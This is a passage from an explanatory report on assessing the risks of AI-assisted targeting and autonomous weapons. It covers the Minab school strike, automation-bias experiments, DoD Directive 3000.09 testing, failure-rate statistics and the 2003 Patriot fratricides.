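The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Defense One (2026) reported the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures later showed separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises the Bloomberg account. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which kept listing the site as military. The Decoder traces that database to the 1980s. The database still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

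Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target. They remained highly confident throughout that it was military, so more reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped.

The earlier calculation shows why it matters whether reviewers use separate evidence. If a second reviewer can also spot 80 per cent of false flags, uses separate evidence and makes unrelated mistakes, the 98 remaining false flags fall to about 20, and 91 per cent of the list is right. If both reviewers rely on the same out-of-date record, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, leaving the figure at 66 per cent. At Minab, many reviewers seem to have relied on what was in effect one source.

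Separate evidence was easy to find. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that an internet search could have prevented the attack, and that Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

Whether AI contributed is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cited senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign, but that does not show what Maven did with this target. In March, Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role, and Semafor's sources blamed people. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said over-reliance on AI had contributed. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated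 imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

The officials claim that people trusted the software to make a check it wasn't making. That is plausible but will remain second-hand until the Pentagon publishes its report. Nothing published so far shows that software mistook the school for a base or chose it without human approval.

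Mistakes like this can happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed ten civilians in 2021. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that it can amplify existing failures. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after staff had assessed and approved them within days. A slower process might still have led to a strike based on the same bad record, but it would have given people more chances to notice the playground.

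### Understanding what the system gets wrong

A reviewer may have both time and a second source and still defer to the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to look.

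In most rounds, the participant then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In the other rounds there was no advice, and the first answer stood.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who knew enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. The measure is rough because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

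In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their main test used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see that the advice was wrong. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

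Those percentages understate the problem because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. In a statistical model fitted only to the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimated error rate was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested an adviser was, whether human or machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. An assessor should hope to see the cadets' pattern in a reviewer, because a reviewer's trust in a tool should depend on the evidence about it.

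Cadets seemed to reject correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it is right. These percentages probably overstate it. They analysed 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which an AI gave advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If those trials include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

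Overriding a machine's correct judgment can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The comparison between cadets and civilians has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and no lives depended on anybody's answer. The experiment also covered only cases in which people followed bad advice, so it could not test whether they failed to act because the machine raised no alarm. That second error is the one officials described at Minab, so the best experiment on future officers provides little evidence about it.

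### Authority to refuse

Some reviewers see that a proposal is wrong and approve it anyway, because their orders or their superiors leave them little choice. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with senior commanders, and researchers will not find it by testing individual operators. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams.

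An assessor can get a simpler indication from the share of proposals a reviewer accepts. In the calculation above, a reviewer who removes 80 per cent of the false flags accepts 288 of 680 proposals, or 42 per cent. If the recorded acceptance rate is instead 95 per cent, or 646 proposals, the reviewer must have accepted at least 456 of the 490 false ones, because only 190 proposals are correct. The assessor needs to know roughly how often the tool is right, since 95 per cent might be the right rate for a very accurate tool.

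Pressure to approve can also come from far above the reviewer. In the Minab case, officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had cut the time available to settle the targets. Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to raise objections, had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that American forces had improved their targeting in earlier years by using several intelligence sources, getting advice on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was military before approving it.

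In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to the officials, a human was also in the loop for such decisions at Minab.

### A working way to stop the attack

The last check applies after approval. In the invented force, suppose a munition takes eight seconds to dive. The camera picture reaches the officer two seconds late, the officer needs five seconds to see that the "launcher" is a crane, and the abort command takes two seconds to arrive. The total is nine seconds, so although the officer formally had the power to stop the munition, it hits the crane one second before the command reaches it.

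The supplier's brochure may give only the two seconds for the command. An assessor needs to time the whole sequence while the officer carries out all their other duties. If two munitions dive at once, the officer will probably reach the second too late even if the first abort works. If the enemy jams the link, no command arrives.

For a strike by aircraft or missile, the assessor should ask who can recall it, how a reviewer with new information reaches that person, and when recall becomes impossible. The force fails the check if the reviewer can only email an office that is closed until morning.

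### Finding the weak points earlier

All five checks are cheaper to make before a force buys the equipment. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for making them during design. The analyst draws a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and marks each point where one passes something to the other. At each point, the analyst goes through a list of general failures, works out what each would look like in this system, and traces its causes and effects through the diagram.

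One failure on the list that can occur when the tool passes a proposal to the officer is unstable output. In the invented force, the tool might label an object a launcher whenever its score is above 50 per cent. A vehicle whose score hovers between 49 and 51 then appears on the officer's screen and vanishes every few seconds. The analyst traces this back to the sharp threshold and forward to its effects on officers, who may learn to ignore the tool, or may give up trying to understand it and accept whatever is on the screen. One repair is to make the label appear at 60 per cent and disappear only below 40.

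Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which would catch the reviewer who approves 95 per cent of proposals. Their worked example is an imaginary air traffic control system, and they offer no evidence that analysts who use the method find more faults than those who do not. They leave the tracing step to the analyst's judgment. The method probably helps most by making designers think about the officer's next move while they can still change the software.

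### Training and interface design

Human reviewers can be worth keeping even if they are not good at the task. The reviewer in the calculation missed one false flag in five but still more than doubled the share of correct proposals. Without a reviewer, the force would be left with all 490 false flags. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they got, even with ten seconds or less to look at each aircraft.

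Interfaces can make those reviewers better. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs push people to question the output and verify it for themselves. Explanations of the output that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

For the target-nomination tool, this suggests hiding its label until the officer has recorded a first judgment. Participants in both aircraft experiments also answered first, but neither experiment tested whether this helped. The screen could also show when somebody last confirmed what the site was used for. At Minab, an old date beside the word "military" might have prompted someone to question the label.

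Software can also do some of the checking. After the strike, Palantir built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Several targeting experts hope software will automatically check targets against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. These checks help only if they use different data from the original nomination. Reviewers could also repeat the error that officials described if they assume the new software catches everything. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

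Training is promising, but the evidence for it is thinner. The cadets' education may explain why they did better than the civilians, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The earlier survey gives a reason to be careful about short courses. If a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it more, an afternoon's introduction could leave officers worse at reviewing than before.

Practice at the task itself may be a safer choice. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right later changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Some of that gap must reflect natural ability. Still, an officer who can recognise a launcher without help has some basis for disagreeing with the tool, so a force should probably have its reviewers keep practising without it.

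Better tools make this more urgent. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen a thousand correct proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one. The planted false proposals from the fourth check might also help by giving reviewers errors to find, provided the force removes every false proposal before anybody can fire on it.

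## Assessing the risk of a single weapon system

A reviewer can watch for a weapon's mistakes only if someone has already identified them. Armed forces try to identify mistakes before they issue the weapon, and they normally assess one weapon at a time. The U.S. Department of Defense set out a detailed procedure for this in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that text. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 procedure is the latest one available to examine.

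### From intended use to approval

Assessors first write down the intended use. For the invented force's munition, this might be to find rocket launchers in open desert, by day, for up to two hours, in an area that civilians have left. This definition determines what counts as a failure and where the tests should take place. It also limits later use, because the directive requires American commanders to use an autonomous weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing and approval. An officer who sent the desert munition over farms would be using it in conditions that nobody had assessed.

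The next step is a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They judge it by its expected use, because soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully. For an artillery shell, lawyers can largely answer the last question from its range and scatter. For a munition that chooses which vehicle to attack, they need to know how often it chooses wrongly and in what surroundings, so they depend on the engineers' test results.

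No outside body checks these reviews, and states need not publish them. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The directive doesn't mention Article 36, but it calls for a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before the weapon reaches troops.

Engineers also have to verify that the software does what its designers specified, but they will not find every error. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rates of 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Many may be harmless, but nobody can be sure which. Recognition software that learns from pictures is harder to check, because an engineer cannot read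 its rules line by line.

Some of a weapon system's code may now also come from AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules, in force since September 2026, that require developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The rules apply to software across the Pentagon, not only to weapons.

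Testers then try the weapon under realistic conditions. The directive calls for tests against an enemy who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures, along with repeated cyber tests. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data to fix faults found in the field.

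Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. In the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan exists. In the second, they check the test results, training and controls, and confirm that someone will watch for changes in surroundings, data or use that could make the weapon fail. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revised text, which includes a full-page flow chart, turned an amorphous process into a procedure that officials can follow.

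In the invented force, the munition needs both rounds of senior approval, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The air-defence battery probably needs neither round, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend troops' bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The target-nomination tool is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it.

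It is unclear how often the Pentagon has carried out such reviews, if at all, or how thorough they have been. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the directive's 2012 version. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department still discloses little about how it applies the directive.

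A weapon that has passed senior review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. After smaller software changes, testers check that the critical safety features still work. It can be hard to judge from the change itself whether it is substantial, because an update meant to help the munition recognise launchers at night might also alter how it responds to a hay lorry in daylight.

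### What a clean test record can prove

If testers fly the munition 300 times and it never attacks the wrong vehicle, its failure rate may still be well above zero. A munition that fails on average once in a thousand flights has about a 74% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure.

If the munition fails with probability p on each flight, the probability of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean flights, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than the bound, more than 95 per cent of such test series would contain at least one failure.

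| Flights with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrongful attacks by 100 munitions at that rate, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |

The middle row shows the 1 in 100 rate from the first section. A system with three hundred perfect flights could therefore still carry out one wrongful attack, killing two civilians, each time the force launches all its munitions.

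Reaching the bottom row is expensive because a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so 3,000 live trials would use up thirty times the force's whole stock. Testers can save money by carrying the munition's camera and software on an ordinary aircraft, or by simulating flights, which the directive encourages. Carrying the camera on an aircraft tests target recognition but not the munition's dive. A simulator includes only situations its programmers thought of, and the munition will probably fail in situations they didn't think of.

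If the munition fails once in the 300 flights, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. Engineers will want to repair the fault and leave that flight out of the count, but strictly speaking the other 299 flights tested the old software, not the repaired version. Retraining the recognition software creates the same problem. Although quick reprogramming lets a force correct mistakes, each new version starts with no test record. Running the new version on recordings of earlier flights is inexpensive and should catch an old error that has come back, but it is less likely to reveal a new one.

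### When the war differs from the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Three hundred passes over the same five lorries on one sunny afternoon are closer to five trials than to 300. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", while its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions. A clean record is evidence of reliability, but a commander who moves the weapon somewhere new is relying on its robustness.

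Suppose the munition has the camouflage-netting fault described in the second section. The test range is in the desert, where nobody covers hay with nets, and all 300 flights are clean. The force then deploys to a farming valley, where one flight in ten passes over a lorry under a net, and the munition attacks it every time. The testers calculated the bound correctly, but it holds only for desert conditions. In the valley the failure rate is 10 per cent, ten times the bound, and the hundred munitions make ten wrongful attacks on average instead of one.

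Even a large set of trials gives limited assurance about farmland if only a few flights cross it. If 15 of the 300 flights cross farmland and all are clean, the bound for farmland is roughly 3/15, or 20 per cent. If one farmland flight in ten meets a net, there is also about a one in five chance that none of the 15 will meet one. A force that intends to fight in several kinds of terrain needs enough trials in each.

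An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. Once they learn about the netting, they can throw nets over civilian lorries to draw the munitions away from real launchers, triggering a rare fault as often as they like. The directive's requirement for realistic countermeasures is meant to address this, but colleagues who play the enemy in tests can only use tricks they think of.

Sometimes the missing condition is ordinary. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing.

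### How much harm a failing weapon can do

A failure rate does not measure how bad a failure would be. Scharre calls this part of operational risk "damage potential", the damage a failing weapon could do before a human can correct it. It depends on where the weapon operates, how destructive it is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person needs to notice the failure and stop it.

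He compares anti-radar weapons by keeping the sensor and software the same and varying everything else. Suppose each weapon starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. HARM, a missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search very little ground, so it probably won't find a wrong target. Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, but it can attack only once. A hypothetical drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

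If that drone had to ask a person before each shot, the person could refuse any more after seeing the first mistake. Scharre accepts that a human may not prevent the first wrong strike, but values the human for preventing the ones that would follow.

Suppose the invented force's battery holds 16 missiles and fires one every five seconds. If it starts firing at friendly aircraft and the officer takes 30 seconds to notice and stop it, it fires six missiles. If the officer is busy with a munition's picture for 90 seconds, it fires all 16. The battery can therefore do nearly three times as much damage when the officer is distracted. The directive probably exempts it from senior review, which is reasonable only if the supervising officer can intervene in time. The timed abort trial from the previous section therefore matters more for the battery than this exemption would suggest.

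Damage potential is most useful when nobody trusts the failure rate. A commander who doubts that the tests resembled the valley where the battery is deployed can load four missiles instead of 16, so that no fault can cause the battery to fire more than four. This reduces protection, since a battery with four missiles may run out during a real attack.

Shot counts can be a misleading measure of risk in a crisis, when one missile fired at the wrong ship might start a war. Scharre raises this danger with drones that can patrol before any fighting begins, because sending one out armed and fully autonomous could leave the decision to start hostilities to the machine. He also tells armed forces to look beyond the single weapon and add up the potential damage from every weapon of the same type in use at once, because identical software can fail in all of them together.

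### Why assess weapons one at a time

One programme office is responsible for a single weapon, and if the weapon fails its trials, that office can delay it, pay for more test flights or cancel it. When a fault appears only after several offices have connected their equipment, each office can claim that its own part worked, and it may be nobody's job to fix the combination.

A single weapon is also more practical to test. Flying one munition three hundred times is expensive but possible, but running three hundred exercises with all 102 systems, each in different conditions, would take years, and engineers would have changed the software by the end. Testers can also trace a failure more easily in one system because there are fewer possible causes.

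Existing law also fits the assessment of single weapon systems. States already have lawyers who review new weapons under Article 36, and the Pentagon's senior officials approve weapon systems, so the next review can start without a new treaty. The fit is imperfect because Article 36 also covers new "means or methods of warfare", which a state could read as including a new way of using several weapons together.

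Tan raises the main difficulty, which is that future weapons could be parts of a larger mesh of connected platforms, so most of the autonomy may not lie in the weapon itself. In the invented force, the nomination tool might propose an area, and a munition would then choose a vehicle within it. A test of the munition takes the area as given, so it cannot show whether the tool tends to propose areas full of hay lorries.

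This is a good reason to assess the connected force as well, but not to stop assessing its parts. Estimating the risk of the whole force requires the munition's failure rate. And a munition that cannot by itself tell a hay lorry from a launcher should not be connected to other systems.

### The counter-drone memo

The Pentagon has recently relied on the single system as the unit of risk assessment to save time. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the supply of counter-drone weapons and equipment. Officials must now treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer carried, said that the services would not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material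 change creates a new risk".

ExecutiveGov reported that officials also have to use approvals and test results from other services and agencies. When testing indicates low or manageable risk, they are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. A corrected copy of the memo followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes to which lawyers handle the reviews, but no change to the rule on repeating safety reviews.

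The memo could save a lot of time. Suppose three services want the same gun and each spends four months on a safety review. If they do the reviews one after another, the last service gets its answer after a year. Under the memo, the other two services can rely on the first review, so all three could have an answer after four months. Those eight months matter because drones keep flying over bases in the meantime.

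Sharing test results can also improve the evidence. If the Army and the Navy each fly 300 clean trials, each can support a bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. Pooling the results would give them 600 trials and a bound of 0.5 per cent, provided that both tested the same version in comparable conditions. Interim approvals need more care, because 30 clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 10 per cent, even though they may look like evidence of low risk.

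The rule against repeat reviews depends on the assumption that a system's risk stays the same if the system, its configuration and its use do. This is true of a gun with a faulty safety catch, but less certain for a weapon that reacts to whatever is flying nearby. The invented force's battery might pass its safety review in March, when the force has no drones of its own. In June the hundred loitering munitions arrive, and they look much like enemy drones on the battery's sensors. The battery may now shoot them down, even though nobody has altered it and it still defends the same base against the same threat.

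The memo's wording would allow an official to treat the munitions' arrival as a material change and order a new review. Hegseth also made the counter-drone task force a repository for hazard assessments from across the department, which might help someone make the connection. But the office that owns the battery has to learn that another office has bought munitions and realise that this matters, when its own records will show that the battery passed review and has not changed since.

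## Assessing systems that work together in one force

The battery in that example would pass its own tests, and so would the munitions it shoots down. The fault lies in the combination, so assessors can find it only by examining the two together. Unconnected systems can also fail together if they share a defect.

### One defect in a hundred weapons

A common-cause failure happens when one defect or event makes many units fail together. The invented force faces this risk because all hundred munitions run the same recognition software.

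Suppose each of 100 munitions has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail is about 8 in 100 million. Suppose instead that they share a defect, and that on 1 per cent of days something triggers it, perhaps an unusual angle of the sun. On those days, every munition attacks the wrong vehicle.

| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
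|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of all 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

Both forces still have an expected two civilian deaths per full launch, but the force with the shared defect kills 200 civilians in one launch out of a hundred and none in the rest. Until that launch happens, it seems safer than the other force.

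Most real forces would fall in between. If shared triggers account for only a tenth of each munition's risk, the chance that all hundred fail is 0.1 per cent, which is more than ten thousand times the chance of even ten failures if the munitions failed independently.

Flying more munitions on the same day does little to reveal such a defect. If the trigger depends on the day, 300 clean flights spread over ten days count as only ten trials. By the calculation behind the 3/n bound, ten clean trials cannot rule out a shared failure on up to about one day in four.

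A force could buy recognition software from two suppliers and put each product in half the munitions. If each product has its own defect and the triggers are unrelated, the chance that all hundred munitions fail drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance that fifty fail rises to about 1 in 50, and the force has two products to test. The suppliers may also have trained their software on the same pictures, which would probably make the triggers related.

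In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Scharre warned of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces.

### Errors that spread

Connected systems can also pass on an error that starts in one of them. If a munition searches an area that the nomination tool proposed, its camera seems to provide a second check. Suppose the tool mislabels a netted hay lorry 5 per cent of the time and the munition makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate. Both then get it wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of cases. If both use the same software, the munition will probably repeat the tool's mistake, and both will be wrong in closer to 5 per cent of cases. The officer then becomes more confident in a wrong answer because the two systems agree.

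Rules that make sense separately can conflict. Suppose engineers programme the munitions to fly back to a field beside the base if the data link fails, so that they don't attack anything unsupervised. Without the link, the battery is set to treat every unidentified aircraft near the base as hostile, so it fires at the returning munitions.

A change to one system may also disrupt another that hasn't changed. Suppose the recognition software gives each object a score, and the tool proposes anything above 60. Engineers retrain the software, and the new version scores everything higher. They raise the munitions' threshold to match, and the munitions pass their tests again, but nobody raises the tool's threshold. The officer then gets twice as many proposals and has half as long to review each one.

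### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did its main job well. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But two of the eleven American engagements hit friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

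The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the jet began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification signal, but the jet's transponder did not reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

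On 2 April a Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the plane for a missile and reported it to a command centre. The centre made the same mistake, as did a second battery. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

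Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who assessed both shootdowns for the Army, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. He writes that radar interference produced a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby because they wanted to check again before any shot, but they left the system in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

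The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Either way, testing one battery alone would not have reproduced the accident, which required an order from outside the battery.

| Where the fault lay | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the battery | The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet | By Hawley's account, a false track and an automatic mode that fired once a launcher was ready |
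| Identification | The jet's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal | Operators at two batteries and the command centre all took the track for a missile |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still in transit, leaving only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery | Each mistaken report seemed to confirm the others |
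| Doctrine, training and planning | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and the return route took no account of the batteries | By Hawley's account, standby served as a safety catch, but the officer did not know, or forgot, what "ready" would do |

Better tests of single systems would have helped. Cutting the power to a Tornado's transponder on the ground could have shown that the cockpit gave no warning of the failure. But testers could not have learned from a battery on a test range that its radio equipment would arrive late for the war, or that friendly jets would descend towards it.

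The choice of what to examine also affected the official explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the failed transponder and said the crew had followed procedure. The British board of inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Someone who accepts the first explanation would fix the transponder, but the British recommendations also included closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations.

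The Defense Science Board also thought the number of flights mattered. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to make a mistake. If there were two million chances, two shootdowns would be a failure rate of one in a million, and testers would need three million trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate. Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

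### A procedure for the connected force

Assessors must first decide what to include. Hawley suggested a usable rule in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). He counted as part of Patriot's "work system" all the command and control inside the unit, plus anything outside it that affects a decision to fire. Under this rule, the assessment of the invented force would cover all 102 systems, the data link and the officer, as well as the engineers who update the software and whoever plans the routes of friendly aircraft. Hawley also wanted the military to analyse and test crew and equipment together, within their organisation.

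Assessors next map the dependencies. For each system, they record what information it receives and from where, what it does if that information is wrong or missing, and which parts it shares with other systems. The map of the invented force would show that everything depends on the recognition software, the data link and the officer. A map of the Patriot battery in Kuwait would have shown that it had only one working way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

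Assessors then look for unsafe interactions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a matter of control, because an accident can happen even when every component works if nobody enforces a necessary limit. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask how each command could become dangerous and look for the causes.

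The table does this for one command in the invented force, the officer's order for the battery to hold fire while munitions fly back over the base.

| How the command could go wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The officer does not give it | The battery fires at the munitions |
| The officer gives it at the wrong moment | Enemy drones are approaching, and the battery lets them through |
| The officer gives it too late | The battery has already fired its first missiles |
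| The officer lifts it too soon | The battery shoots down the last few munitions |
| The officer leaves it on too long | The base has no air defence |
| The officer gives it, but the battery does not receive it | The battery fires, and the officer believes it is holding |

The analysts next look for what could cause the problem in each row. The officer might fail to give the order because they are studying a picture from another munition, or because no screen shows the returning munitions and the battery's field of fire together. One remedy is a return corridor in which the battery may not fire without the officer's consent. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft after 2003. The analysts then have to check this remedy against the same table, where the second row reveals a new problem, since an enemy drone could follow the munitions into the corridor.

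In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, Leveson's student McCarthy (2013) applied the accident-investigation version of her approach to the Tornado accident. He worked upwards from the aircraft and battery to the headquarters that commanded the whole war. He concluded that the radio relay was too slow for the crew to ask about a target during an attack, but that battalion headquarters could have used it beforehand to send them narrower criteria for recognising missiles, which the crew could have entered by hand. The British summary does not mention this option. McCarthy relied on published findings and already knew the outcome, so his analysis is weak evidence that the method would have prevented the accident.

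The next step is to test the systems together, for example by feeding one system's wrong output into another, cutting the data link, or updating only one system. Testers can do much of this with real control equipment and simulated aircraft, but the crew must take part and the tests must include events the crew doesn't expect. Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

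Finally, assessors decide where a human check would stop an error from spreading. If the tool sends one search area to all hundred munitions, a mistake in that area affects every weapon. An officer could check the area fully in five minutes, whereas spending two minutes on each of a hundred dives would take more than three hours. The approval of software updates is another good place for a human check, since one bad version would reach the whole force.

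The officer can also launch in waves. If the officer releases ten munitions first and checks the results before releasing the rest, a shared defect causes ten wrongful attacks instead of a hundred, provided the officer recognises the mistake. Expected deaths from the defect then fall from 0.01 × 100 × 2 = 2 to 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. However, the first wave warns the enemy. People who believe a human must approve every strike would not accept these checks as a substitute.

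A human check can disable a defence if it is put in the wrong place. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission from another headquarters, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires the battery's own operators to consent to each engagement.

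### Whether such accidents are inevitable

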